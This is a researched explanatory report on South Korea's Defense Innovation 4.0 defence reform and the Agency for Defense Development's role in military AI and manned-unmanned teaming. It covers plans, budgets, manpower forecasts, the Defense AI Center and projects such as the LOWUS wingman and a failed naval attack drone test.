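# The Agency for Defense Development in South Korea's Defense Innovation 4.0 plan

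## What are Defense Innovation 4.0 and the Agency for Defense Development?

Defense Innovation 4.0 is a plan by South Korea's Ministry of National Defense to turn a large conscript military into a smaller one that relies on artificial intelligence, robots and uncrewed vehicles. The ministry conceived it in 2022, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, and issued it in March 2023. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD) is the state laboratory that has designed much of the country's weaponry since 1970. President Lee Jae-myung, in office since June 2025, has begun a separate defence reform, so the status of the 2023 plan is not straightforward.

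### Where the plan came from

Yoon's government made Defense Innovation 4.0 national task 103 on its list of policy commitments in 2022. In its *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, the defence ministry (국방부) put the plan second among six priorities for running defence, behind all-round readiness. By August 2022 a team was meeting to push it forward. At the second meeting, the defence minister, Lee Jong-sup, asked for the budget to favour manned-unmanned combat systems and the "three-axis" defence against North Korean missiles, according to Yang's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*.

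The Ministry of National Defense (국방부) explained its reasoning in a concept paper of the same year, *국방혁신 4.0*. It was disappointed with the previous reform. From 2006 it had cut troops slowly, to avoid leaving a gap in the country's defences, with the aim of a standing force of 500,000 by 2022. By its own account, this made the military lighter but did little to replace troops with advanced weapons. Gradually reforming everything at once was too slow a way to adopt new technology. The ministry also conceded that civilians are ahead of the military in AI, big data and robotics, and that it would have to change laws and institutions to use their work.

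The "4.0" has two meanings, according to *Defense Innovation 4.0*, a set of English web pages from the Ministry of National Defense. It refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for AI, drones, robotics and similar technologies, and to the ministry's count of this as its fourth plan for a dramatic change in defence. The first plan, in 1988, brought in a joint command system. The second, a five-year modernisation plan, followed in 1998. The third was the 2006 reform, which gained a legal basis in the National Defense Reform Act.

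The ministry unveiled the basic plan on 3 March 2023. Press coverage, including The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept* (2023), focused on North Korea. South Korea already had a "Kill Chain", a fixed-order procedure for striking missiles before launch. Under the new "Kill Web", officers in the field could change targets during the procedure, and cyberattacks and electronic warfare would help stop a launch. In May 2023 Yoon set up a presidential Defense Innovation Committee with eight civilian members, according to Asia Economy.

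### Five fields and sixteen tasks

The ministry's English pages divide the plan as follows.

| Field | Tasks | What the ministry set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles | 1–3 | Expand the three-axis defence, add AI-based decision-making and unmanned strike, create a Strategic Command |
| Strategy and operations | 4–5 | Develop a more proactive strategy and new operational concepts |
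| Core advanced forces | 6–8 | Build a manned-unmanned combat system, prepare for space, cyber and electromagnetic warfare, link all domains under one command system |
| Structure and training | 9–12 | Redesign units, train with simulations, strengthen the reserves, educate technical specialists |
| Research and acquisition | 13–16 | Open up defence research, buy weapons faster, lay the foundations for defence AI, reorganise defence science |

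The concept paper had listed research and acquisition first, with the three-axis defence as one item under advanced forces. The finished plan lists North Korea first, as a field of its own, and research last. The order of a list may not mean much, but the change fits how Yoon's government presented the plan in public.

Task 6 matters most for unmanned systems. The ministry uses the phrase "manned-unmanned complex combat system" for what is usually called manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) in English, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles, aircraft or ships operate as a single force. In an infantry unit that travels in armoured vehicles, for example, scout drones fly ahead to look for the enemy and attack drones strike what the scouts find, then the soldiers, who have stayed back, move in. The army was working on this before the plan, in a modernisation programme called Army Tiger 4.0. In December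 2021, it planned to finish combat experiments by 2023 and then hold trial operations with two battalion-sized units in wheeled armoured vehicles, according to Asia Economy's *Combat Systems Integrated with Advanced Technologies*.

The Ministry of National Defense plans to make uncrewed forces more autonomous in three stages. In the first, people operate the machines from a remote control centre. In the second, pilot units try out automation. In the third, semi-automation spreads and full automation follows. Each service is to test the systems in pilot units and fix any problems before extending them to its other units. The outline includes no dates and no rule on who authorises a weapon to fire.

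The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, describes a ministry roadmap for AI that does have dates. The first stage, due by 2023, was AI that helps to analyse images from surveillance systems. By 2027, uncrewed combat vehicles and boats should be able to recognise things and make judgements about them, which counts as semi-autonomy in the roadmap. From 2028, the ministry planned to add "decision intelligence" and so reach full autonomy. The roadmap's stages are based on which mental tasks the software takes over, while the other scheme is based on how people control the machines, so a vehicle could be far along on one scale and not on the other.

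Task 6 also includes a trial of unmanned security at the general outposts (GOPs), the guard positions along the fence south of the Demilitarized Zone. Under task 9, the Ministry of National Defense planned to design whole units around manned-unmanned and robot systems and to work out how large the standing force should be.

The research tasks affect a state laboratory more directly. In task 13 the Ministry of National Defense promised an "open" research system shared by the military, industry, universities and research institutes, a larger research budget, and the means for each armed service to do its own research. Task 14 was to shorten the process of turning a stated need into a finished weapon. Task 15 covered a legal basis for defence AI, high-performance computing and a Defense AI Center, due in 2024.

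When the plan started, the Ministry of National Defense put South Korean AI technology at 87.8% of the American level. Researchers at the Korea Research Institute for defense Technology planning and advancement (KRIT), which plans and evaluates defence research projects, were more pessimistic about teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft. 신, 김 and colleagues (2023) wrote in *기술 수준 평가 기반 국방 항공 유·무인 복합체계 발전방안 연구* that leading countries were already bringing such systems into service while South Korea had trouble securing the technology. The two assessments measure different things, and the second is closer to what task 6 requires.

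### The manpower argument

The ministry's strongest reason for the plan is demographic. South Korea had about 290,000 men aged 20 in 2021. In its 2022 concept paper, the ministry expected that number to fall to 244,000 in 2030, 227,000 in 2035 and 135,000 in 2040 (the English pages round the last figure to 130,000). If conscription rules stayed the same, it expected a standing force of 350,000 to 365,000 in 2040.

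The drop is serious because it more than halves the maximum number of conscripts. If conscripts serve for 18 months, the military can have at most about one and a half year-groups of young men serving as conscripts at any time. That maximum was roughly 435,000 in 2021, but would be about 200,000 with 135,000 men in each year-group. The real number would be lower because some men fail the medical, do alternative service or become officers.

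Later ministry figures show the same trend. 송 (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, reports 332,000 men aged 20 in 2019, 257,000 in 2022 and a forecast of about 120,000 in 2043. Such forecasts are unusually reliable, at least up to the early 2040s, because nearly all the men concerned have already been born.

It is much less certain that more machines can make up for having fewer men. In the concept paper, the ministry expected manned-unmanned teaming to make a smaller force workable, reduce wartime deaths and save money, but it did not estimate how many soldiers a given number of machines would replace. Drones also need people to fly them, repair them, interpret their camera footage and keep their communications running. *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다* (송, 2026) gives the example of the American MQ-9 Reaper, which flies with nobody aboard but has a basic crew of a pilot and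 a sensor operator, supported by a ground station, satellite links and maintenance staff. Machines are most likely to reduce the number of people needed for work such as watching a fence, where many people spend long hours waiting for something to happen. In other work, they may mostly change which people the military needs.

### ADD and the bodies around it

The government of President Park Chung Hee founded ADD in August 1970. A year earlier the United States had announced the Nixon Doctrine, under which Asian allies were to take on more of their own defense, and about 20,000 American troops left South Korea. Park wanted South Korea to be able to arm itself. ADD began in 1971 with emergency prototypes of basic weapons, and by 1978 it had successfully tested the country's first ballistic missile, derived from the American Nike Hercules. Its later work includes the Hyunmoo missiles, the K2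 tank, the K9 howitzer and the radar of the KF-21 fighter.

ADD is headquartered in Daejeon, south of Seoul, and has separate research institutes for ground, maritime and aerospace technology. It had 3,432 employees in 2023 and a budget of 1.485 trillion won (about 1.2 billion US dollars) in 2022. Its funding comes through the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the government body that buys the military's weapons and oversees ADD.

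Broadly, the ministry sets policy and the armed services state what they need. DAPA manages procurement and funds the research. KRIT plans, manages and evaluates research projects, while ADD does research itself, especially where the risk is high or the market is too small to attract companies. ADD has usually led development of the key technologies, and private firms have developed the remaining components and manufactured the finished product.

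The government has been trying to speed up this slow arrangement. Officials used to handle a service's request, a preliminary study and a check of the requirement one after another. An amended acquisition law merges these steps from 1 July 2026, according to 국방부's *방위사업법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026). In August 2026, DAPA presented the president with plans for a rapid acquisition system for AI and drones, according to Kim's *"Korea's Defense Industry Is Irreplaceable" Declaration* (2026). Both measures continue what task 14 began, though under a different president.

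### Is the plan still in force?

The Asan Institute argued that a reform like Defense Innovation 4.0 must outlast the government that starts it. It thought this one could, because the defense ministry had already turned to manned-unmanned teaming under Yoon's predecessor, Moon Jae-in, as an answer to the falling birth rate. A successor has since replaced the plan in name, but much of its substance survives.

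Yoon lost office after declaring martial law in December 2024. On 17 September 2025, three months into Lee's term, the ministry convened a task force to write a new Basic Plan for Defense Reform, according to Asia Economy's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*. The ministry again based its plan on the Defense Reform Act, set 2040 as the target year and promised to finish it by mid-2026. The ministry still used the term "defense innovation" in at least one job title, since the task force's secretary was its Director of Defense Innovation Planning.

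The goals hardly changed under the new government. In a New Year message on 1 January 2026, 국방부's *鵬程萬里* (2026), the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that the new government's "defence reform roadmap" would begin in earnest that year. Ahn called for an AI-based manned-unmanned combat system and a structure that needs fewer troops. Both aims appear in the 2022 concept paper in almost the same Korean words. In February AI-based defence became one of twelve strategic fields in the government's national AI plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). On 17 March Ahn gave the National Assembly six priorities for the year, including defence reform to build an AI-based military, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026). By 9 June the slogan was a "smart, elite" military, and Ahn wanted AI-based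 systems to take over surveillance at the general outposts and along coasts and rivers, according to Jeon's *Defense minister calls for AI-driven military overhaul to meet shifting war paradigm* (2026). Ahn did not mention Defense Innovation 4.0 by name in the New Year message, nor did the minister announce its repeal.

Lee's government has added detailed personnel targets. 뉴스토마토's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) covers the ministry's report to the president on 5 August 2026. The active force, now about 450,000, would shrink by about 100,000 in three stages by 2040. Counting civilians and standing reservists, the defence workforce would fall from about 560,000 to 500,000. Ordinary soldiers would drop from 60% of the active force to 37%, and career personnel (officers and non-commissioned officers) would rise from 40% to 63%. On those figures, the military would have roughly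 140,000 fewer ordinary soldiers and 40,000 more career personnel than today.

The resulting total of about 350,000 is at the bottom of the range in the 2022 concept paper. The ministry then treated that figure as a forecast of what conscription would yield, but now uses it as a planning target. Its criticism of earlier reforms has also changed. In 2022 it complained that they had adopted technology too slowly, but in August 2026 an official told reporters that they had cut troops too fast.

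The largest departure from the 2023 plan is "selective enlistment", which would let young men choose between short service as an ordinary soldier and a longer, better-paid term as a technical non-commissioned officer. A June 2026 proposal would cut the short option from 18 months to 10, according to *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026). By the arithmetic above, that would further lower the maximum number of ordinary soldiers, so the scheme depends on enough recruits choosing the longer term. On 13 August the presidential office promised details by the end of the year and a start in 2027, according to *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”* (이, 2026). President Lee repeated the commitment in a speech on Armed Forces Day, 1 October.

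The ministry plans to have about 30 times as many drones by 2040 as it has now, according to 송. It has published neither the current number nor the target, so the multiple cannot be checked. It has two more concrete goals, which are to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030 and to cut outpost guards from about 22,000 to about 6,000 around 2040. The cut in guards would apply the trial from task 6 on a far larger scale, and it depends on the ministry's tests at each stage. In October the ministry was also seeking a defence AI law before the end of 2026, 이 (2026) reported in *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정*. Task 15 had included a legal basis for defence AI.

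The new basic plan missed its mid-2026 deadline. In August it still needed a review by the Defense Reform Committee and the president's approval. 송 reported that in early September the ministry was still drafting the plan and had not decided the ratio of soldiers to career personnel. The National Assembly has nonetheless approved a defence budget of 72.66 trillion won for 2027, 7.3% more than in 2026, with AI forces among its main items (이, 2026, *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정*).

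## What part does the plan give to ADD?

Defense Innovation 4.0 explicitly assigns very little to ADD. The Ministry of National Defense's English outline of tasks 13 to 16, which cover research and acquisition, does not name the agency. The argument that ADD has a large role relies mainly on a companion document, the ministry's Basic Plan for Defense Science and Technology Innovation for 2023–2037 (the "science plan"), and even that document supports much of the argument only by inference.

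The law requires the ministry to write a science plan every five years, covering the next 15 years. ADD contributed to this one as a member of the task force that began work in November 2021, alongside the ministry, DAPA, KRIT, the armed services and others. The ministry finalized the plan in April 2023, a month after it unveiled Defense Innovation 4.0.

### What the ministry put in writing

The science plan has five strategies: investing in advanced technology, loosening the rules on research, reorganising its governance, training people and building facilities, and working with civilian and foreign researchers. The strategies contain 17 tasks, which the ministry split into 41 smaller ones, each with a timeframe and a responsible body. Those bodies are the ministry, DAPA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the armed services. ADD is not responsible for any of the 41, including the one covering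 AI and manned-unmanned teaming.

This matters less than it might seem, because the ministry and DAPA pay for research and mostly leave others to do it. ADD is an obvious candidate. Still, its name comes up in the descriptions of only four tasks, and three of those give it a minor part:

- ADD, KRIT and the military's quality agency are to help the armed services plan and carry out research with companies and universities.
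- The ministry is to gain more power to coordinate and control ADD, DAPA and KRIT.
- ADD is to join a proposed "cluster" of agencies and laboratories, and to meet regularly with the Joint Chiefs and the services.

Only the fourth task gives ADD a job of its own. Its testing institute is to take the lead in developing test methods and training specialists to use them.

The ministry picked the technologies and left DAPA to decide how South Korea would get them, including who would develop each one. Every year DAPA writes an implementation plan and a technology planning document, in which it sets the funding programme, timing and method of acquisition for each technology.

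### The 30 technologies

The ministry chose 30 "defence strategic technologies" to carry out Defense Innovation 4.0 effectively. It judged candidates on strategic importance, novelty, urgency and the chance of success. For each of the ten fields, it also compared the competitiveness of the defence and civilian sectors as shares totalling 100%.

| Field | Technologies | Defence sector's share |
|---|---|---|
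| AI | Battlefield awareness and judgement; integrated command decisions; smart logistics and support; defence AI platform | 48.8% |
| Manned-unmanned teaming | Cooperation between crewed and uncrewed systems; autonomous missions; next-generation soldier equipment | 49.8% |
| Quantum | Encrypted communication; sensors | 47.3% |
| Space | Surveillance from space; precise satellite navigation; tracking of objects in space; spacecraft | 48.7% |
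| Energy | Directed energy; new power sources | 48.7% |
| Advanced materials | Semiconductors and electronic materials; structural materials for extreme conditions; special functional materials | 50.1% |
| Cyber and networks | Hyperconnected networks; cyber warfare; metaverse training | 49.2% |
| Sensors and electronic warfare | Next-generation sensors; sensor fusion; electronic warfare | 50.3% |
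| Propulsion | Advanced engines; hypersonic propulsion; underwater propulsion | 50.9% |
| Countering weapons of mass destruction | Missile defence; powerful precision strike; chemical, biological and radiological defence | 55.6% |

These shares are little help in dividing the work, because the two sectors are almost level in nine of the ten fields. Defence has a clear lead only in countering weapons of mass destruction.

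### Secret, unprofitable and long-term

The science plan describes the division of labour between public and private research in one sentence. The ministry wrote that it had redefined the roles as the civilian sector grew. Public bodies would develop technology that is secret, unprofitable or slow to mature, while private ones would concentrate on commercialising technology and developing ordinary weapons.

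It would be easy to read this as reserving secret AI for ADD, but I would not put much weight on it.

The sentence comes from a review of the previous policy, where the ministry lists the division as already achieved. It refers to "public" research in general and does not mention ADD. A few pages later, the ministry admits that talks on how to divide work with civilians are only beginning.

Better evidence comes from two years earlier, in April 2021, when DAPA told the National Assembly that ADD would reorganise to focus on secret weapons and "future-challenge" technology, meaning high-risk research that no armed service has yet requested, according to Yang, in *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development*. That statement names ADD and matches the public half of the division. It predates Defense Innovation 4.0, so the plan inherited this role for ADD.

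The share of defence research projects led by companies, universities and research institutes outside ADD rose from 35.7% in 2018 to 55.1% in 2022. These figures count projects regardless of size, so ADD may still have led the larger ones. The science plan also requires officials to check whether civilians have already developed something usable before approving a new project.

One of the four AI technologies, integrated command decisions, is meant to produce software that analyses the state of a battle and proposes the best course of action to a commander. For the first five years, the ministry expects the software to follow fixed rules, with human analysts and commanders in charge. Within 15 years, it should learn from data and suggest courses of action. After that, the ministry wants an "AI staff officer" for intelligence and operations.

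In *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰*, KRIT researcher Kim (2023) counted 17 core projects on this technology, under way or planned, at a total cost of about 161 billion won. Kim gives decision support for air defence as an example. Such a tool needs data on threats and engagements that the military will not share freely, and it has essentially one customer, so it counts as public work under the ministry's criteria.

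Kim cites a KRIT survey that put South Korea's defence AI at 77.9% of the leading country's level, 4.1 years behind, and its civilian AI at 81.7%, 2.4 years behind. The long-term aim, as Kim describes it, is to combine the military's own data with the latest civilian learning methods. ADD would therefore probably have to share the work on AI, even though the technology suits it well.

Work on autonomous missions, part of the teaming field, is divided differently. In these missions, a robot tracks the battlefield, its own faults and battery, and the equipment it carries, and uses this information to plan a route, share tasks with other robots and change the plan when something goes wrong. Kim counted 42 projects, worth about 466 billion won. The ministry saw an opportunity in self-driving cars and air taxis, which could supply much of the route planning. But carmakers have little reason to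 work on vehicles that must cope with jamming or enemy fire, so that work falls to public research or to firms on military contracts. The ministry admitted that it had no systematic strategy for investing in unmanned and autonomous technology.

Neither Kim's figures nor the science plan show how many of these projects ADD runs.

### Money and people

Defence research spending rose from 3.28 trillion won in 2019 to 5.15 trillion in 2023. The share going to core technology (research towards weapons the services expect to need) and future-challenge technology rose from 9% in 2019 to 21% in 2022, and to 27% in 2023 as calculated from the budget lines. Spending on the development of complete weapons fell from a peak of 2.22 trillion won in 2020 to 1.58 trillion in 2023. This shift towards early, risky research should suit ADD, although companies and universities can compete for much of the same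 money.

AI received about 2% of defence research funding at the start, or roughly 100 billion won. The ministry planned to raise that share to 5% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. In 2022, teaming received 11% of the money in the three main technology programmes, more than any other strategic field, while AI was not among the top five.

The ministry also wanted research to grow from 9% of the defence budget in 2023 to 10% in 2027, and expected to spend about 30.5 trillion won on it over those five years. If research does reach 10% of the 2027 defence budget of 72.66 trillion won, it will receive about 7.3 trillion won that year.

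ADD depends heavily on project money. In 2022 the government budgeted 857 billion won for the running costs and policy studies of ADD and two other defence institutes combined. ADD's own budget that year was 1.485 trillion won, so at least 40% of it must have come from other sources, presumably mostly research projects. DAPA's yearly choices therefore affect ADD greatly, whatever the 15-year plan contains.

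In January 2023 ADD had 3,109 authorised permanent research posts. The ministry did not say how many of these were in AI. It estimated that South Korea had about 16,100 AI researchers across public institutes and industry combined. It gave no number for unmanned systems, but said the researchers were spread across several institutes and too few to meet demand. The ADD teams it did count were small, with about 40 people in advanced aircraft engines and about ten in quantum technology.

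The ministry put South Korea's defence technology at 79% of the American level in 2021, ninth in the world. The country ranked somewhat higher in command and control (sixth) and unmanned ground systems (seventh). The target for 2037 is 90% and sixth place overall, which looks ambitious given that the score was 78% in 2008, peaked at 81% in 2015 and then slipped back. South Korea has roughly kept pace as American technology has advanced, which is an achievement, but it has not closed the gap.

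### From technology centre to AI institute

ADD's reorganisation began before Defense Innovation 4.0 existed. In 2021 the agency added institutes for missiles, advanced science and technology, and testing, all three of which cut across its land, sea and air divisions, according to Grevatt's *Seoul restructures ADD to stimulate military-technology advances*. ADD wanted its researchers to focus more on priorities such as missiles, space systems and advanced materials. According to Yang, DAPA's report to parliament added AI to the fields that would get technology centres.

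The ministry announced the Defense AI Center in July 2022. As Kim explains, the services, DAPA and the laboratories each did their own AI work without coordination. The centre was to link their planning, data management and development, and to play a central part in manned-unmanned teaming.

The Defense AI Center opened on 1 April 2024, according to OECD's *South Korea Launches Defense AI Center to Advance Military Technology* (2024). The ministry placed it at ADD's site in Daejeon, with about 110 civilian and military staff, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*. It was to focus on AI for teaming, battlefield awareness, and military uses of civilian AI. The defence and science ministers also signed an agreement to cooperate on AI, semiconductors, space and cyberspace. Under the agreement, universities and state institutes could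 have their research verified at civilian and military facilities.

The centre is the firmest link between Defense Innovation 4.0 and ADD, because task 15 called for it and the ministry chose ADD to host it. But 110 people is a small staff for both coordination and research. By Kim's count, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a civilian state laboratory, had 915 people working on AI.

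By July 2026 ADD had a Defense AI Technology Research Institute. 정 (2026) reports in *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제* that its head, Kwak Ki-ho, told a forum of IT executives that future wars will depend on how fast a military can connect data and run scattered weapons as one force. That is close to the 2024 centre's focus. The institute may be the centre under a new name and with a higher rank, since technology centres sat below institutes in the 2021 structure. It could also be the centre's parent body or a separate one.

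Coordination seems to have moved up to the ministry in the meantime. In November 2025 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, chaired a review of "defence AX", the ministry's drive to bring AI into the military. Officials discussed how to demonstrate AI-based teaming and give companies better access to defence data. The account of the meeting in the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) does not mention ADD. A month later the ministry proposed reviving an assistant minister's post after 20 years to oversee AI planning, according to *South Korean Defence Ministry to restore North Korea policy division* (Ji, 2025).

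The ministry is also setting up research sites with other partners. On 12 October 2026 Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, opened the first of five planned AX hubs, at Pangyo, south of Seoul. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) describes the site, which is run with Ajou University to train robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance. Despite the headline, ADD's centre is two and a half years older. A hub in Daejeon, ADD's home city, will work on AI agents with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology.

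Two of the other hubs are closer to ADD's work. One, in Yongsan, central Seoul, will use classified data for command and control, and another will work on automated target recognition for the Air Force. Under the science plan's division of labour, secret work of this kind would go to public research. Jhoo mentions no role for ADD in any of the five hubs, though that does not rule one out.

### Testing and human control

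AI is hard to test because its performance can change every time developers retrain it. In the science plan, the ministry promised to allow for this in its procedures and to create separate test methods for AI. It assigned that task to itself, with a deadline of 2024. ADD's testing institute has the broader job of developing test methods for advanced weapons, so it could well contribute, but the plan does not give it a specific role in AI.

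ADD does have a published role in setting AI standards, as one member among many. Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the military's quality agency formed a working group of about 30 experts from the ministry, DAPA, the services, ADD, companies and civilian AI bodies. The first two standards, one for data quality and one for model performance, were to cover software that detects and tracks objects in images. Standards for decision support and autonomous systems were to follow.

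Neither the 41 tasks nor the group's stated aims include a role for ADD in keeping humans in control of weapons. This matters because the ministry wants machines to carry out missions without an operator after about 15 years. Before then, an operator would at first intervene during the mission, and later only supervise. The science plan's description of these stages does not distinguish driving or scouting from firing a weapon. According to 오 (2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, the ministry presents its planned defence AI law as a way to build trust in military AI. The law could settle who must approve the use of force, and whether ADD has to design its systems around that rule.

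## What has ADD achieved in AI and manned-unmanned teaming?

ADD's clearest achievement in manned-unmanned teaming is a stealthy uncrewed jet, developed with Korean Air to fly alongside a piloted fighter. ADD had received the first aircraft for ground tests by October 2025 and plans a flight under a pilot's control in 2027. It is also involved in developing an attack drone, a reconnaissance drone, command software and a future tank. Only the reconnaissance drone is close to fielding, and it is not really a teaming system.

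These projects are only part of ADD's work. KRIT's Kim counted 59 projects, under way or planned, in command decisions and autonomous missions alone.

| Project | ADD's role | Companies | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman aircraft (LOWUS) | Started the project, did the basic design, works on engine and radar | Korean Air, Hanwha Aerospace | Demonstrator; teamed flight due in 2027 |
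| Medium attack drone | Developer | Possibly Korean Air | Prototype; crashed twice at sea in August 2026 |
| Reconnaissance drone (MUAV) | Oversaw development with DAPA | Korean Air, LIG D&A, Hanwha Systems | Production; service entry due in 2027 |
| Battlefield-recognition software | Chose the developer through an affiliated centre | Hanwha Systems | Four-year project planned in 2020; outcome unclear |
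| Successor to the K2 tank | Joint developer; exact share unclear | Hyundai Rotem | Early work; full development due in the early to mid-2030s |

### How a teamed force works

In the Army's TIGER+ exercise at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, on 14 October 2026, reconnaissance drones sent live video to a command post. After a drone found an enemy position, decision-support software recommended weapons for the attack. Officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander gave the order, and a 120-millimetre mortar fired. Three drones carrying grenades then attacked a simulated group of troops (Bahk, 2026, *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*).

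In a more automated force, software would also classify what the sensors pick up, and the command system would assign each uncrewed vehicle a task. The results would go back into the system as data for the next decision. *무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나* (최, 2026) describes this as a loop whose speed and accuracy could decide a battle.

Teaming can also keep people out of danger. A helicopter flying low is an easy target for small anti-aircraft weapons, but a drone can go ahead and find them first. 나 and 김 (2024), in *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고*, use this example and set out NATO's five levels of control over a drone from a crewed aircraft:

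1. The crew receives the drone's data indirectly.
2. The crew receives the data directly from the drone.
3. The crew also operates the drone's cameras or other mission equipment.
4. The crew also flies the drone, except for take-off and landing.
5. The crew controls the whole flight.

The American AH-64D Apache helicopter is at level 2, and the newer AH-64E reaches level 4. Each higher level gives the crew more control over the drone but adds to the work of flying their own aircraft. 나 and 김 therefore want AI to take over formation flying, divide tasks among several drones and recognise targets.

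The same problem affects the manpower argument for the plan, because drones need operators too. The Army wants one person to supervise several machines, but Bahk reports that it still has too few operators and has difficulty making different systems work together.

The defence ministry sorts unmanned systems into four types by their degree of human involvement. *A Study on Force Development of "AI-based Integrated Manned & Unmanned Combat System"* (Baek and Bae, 2023) gives the "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a fighter, as an example of the human-supervised type. It can analyse a situation and plan its own actions, but it needs a person's approval to carry them out. Only a fully autonomous machine would not need that approval.

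This approval has to travel over a data link. South Korea's military communications satellites sit about 36,000 kilometres up, which causes an average delay of half a second. A drone flying at 790 kilometres per hour covers about 110 metres in that time. Satellites in low orbit cut the delay to about 0.025 seconds, in which the drone covers roughly five metres. Baek and Bae recommend using commercial low-orbit satellites because a dedicated military network would take a lot of time and money.

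Jamming is a harder problem than delay. If an enemy cuts the link, the drone must either give up its task or act on earlier instructions. It needs autonomy most in this situation, when a human can do little to check what it is doing. Radios that connect directly to each other can keep a force in contact without fixed infrastructure, but they cannot carry large amounts of data.

Baek and Bae found that some plans for unmanned systems did not cover how to collect data for training their software, and that military units kept their data separately. They thought that even a well-built drone would not fight as intended without training data. They placed South Korean teaming technology somewhere between applied research and practical use, and thought it needed more development before it could go into weapons.

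### The wingman aircraft

Korean Air is building an unmanned wingman with ADD, called the Low Observable Unmanned Wingman System (LOWUS). ADD began the project in November 2021 and completed the basic design, according to Janes. Korean Air was selected in August 2022 to work out the detailed design with ADD and develop the system for linking one crewed aircraft to three or four drones.

DAPA supports LOWUS through its future-challenge programme, as Rajkumar (2025) notes in *Korean Air unveils low observable wingman UAV system technology demonstrator*, so the project is a good example of the high-risk research that DAPA wanted ADD to focus on. LOWUS began before Defense Innovation 4.0, so its launch cannot be credited to the plan.

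ADD and Korean Air unveiled the first "loyal wingman" demonstrator in Busan on 25 February 2025. ADD said it would be able to carry out reconnaissance, electronic warfare and attack missions autonomously. *South Korea unveils 'loyal wingman' tech demonstrator* (Kadidal, 2025) also describes the partners' work on radar-absorbing materials and on reducing the aircraft's radar signature. ADD is also developing a radar and a domestic engine for the aircraft.

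Korean Air had built two prototypes by October 2025. Each is 10.4 metres long, weighs up to 5,700 kilograms at take-off and can carry 400 to 500 kilograms, according to *KAL-ASD reveals new CCA amid plans to flight-test LOWUS loyal wingman* (Kadidal, 2025). Two prototypes are enough to test the basic idea, but ADD would have to build more or simulate the rest to fly the planned formation of three or four drones.

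The first flight of LOWUS has been delayed. In February 2025 ADD expected it by the end of that year, but in October Kilho Lee, a Korean Air manager, told FlightGlobal that it would take place in 2026. The company also planned to start measuring the aircraft's radar signature in flight around April 2026. *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* (Liu, 2026), a November 2026 article from a Chinese military newspaper, still gave about 2027 as the date for the teamed flight, but did not mention that LOWUS had flown.

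For that test, a pilot in another aircraft is to control the drone directly. FlightGlobal reports that the other aircraft will initially be a KT-1, a propeller-driven basic trainer. This is a sensible test of the link and the controls, but it would not show that a fighter pilot could manage the drone in combat. The radar measurements matter just as much for a stealth aircraft, and the military may well keep them secret even if they are good.

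Korean Air, rather than ADD, seems to be doing much of the work on the aircraft's autonomy. Lee said the company had a large team working on it and had formed a partnership with the American defence firm Anduril in August 2025. Korean Air has an interest in emphasising its own role, but the account fits the original division of work, which gave it the teaming system. ADD's contribution is clearer in the airframe, engine and radar than in the AI.

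Engine development is one example of what a state laboratory can contribute. The prototypes use a Ukrainian engine with 5,500 pounds of thrust, which leaves the project dependent on a country at war. On 7 July 2026, Hanwha Aerospace and ADD presented a domestic prototype with the same thrust and began ground tests, according to *한화에어로-국과연, '장수명 무인기 엔진' 국산화...처음 공개* (최, 2026). They also presented a 1,400-horsepower engine for medium-altitude drones.

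The current version of LOWUS is a demonstrator, so even a successful test in 2027 would not put it into service. Korean Air expects to start work on a larger version in 2028, with room for weapons inside the body, and thinks it could enter service in 2032. The government had not set a date when Lee spoke. Lee also forecast that each aircraft would cost at most 20% of the price of a crewed fighter, but the larger version has not been built yet.

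The Air Force plans to pair Korean-made drones with the first version of the KF-21 fighter and the lighter FA-50, and foreign drones with its American-made jets, according to *공군 '로열 윙맨' 투트랙…F-35엔 외산, KF-21엔 국산 무인기 붙인다* (오, 2026). Lee expected LOWUS to fly with later versions of the KF-21, so the Air Force's first Korean wingman could be a different aircraft.

None of these accounts gives the project's budget. Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air's Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans* (2026) reports a state loan of 830 million dollars to Korean Air, but the loan is for expanding the company's work on uncrewed aircraft and air mobility in general, so it isn't a measure of ADD's funding or the cost of LOWUS.

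### An attack drone and a reconnaissance drone

ADD's clearest test result is the failure of its attack drone. On 25 August 2026 the Navy launched the drone from the deck of the amphibious assault ship Marado to scout the area, then track and strike a fast uncrewed boat two kilometres away. It crashed into the sea within seconds. ADD prepared a spare, which also crashed within seconds, according to Xinhua's *韩国国产自杀式无人机海上试飞失败* (2026), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap.

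An ADD official said that the drone had flown steadily in more than 30 tests on land, and that the ship's movement in rough water might have caused a mismatch in the drone's settings. This explanation is plausible because both aircraft failed just after launch, but it comes from the developer and there were only two failures. Neither drone got far enough to search for the boat, so the trial did not test how well the drone tracks or hits a target.

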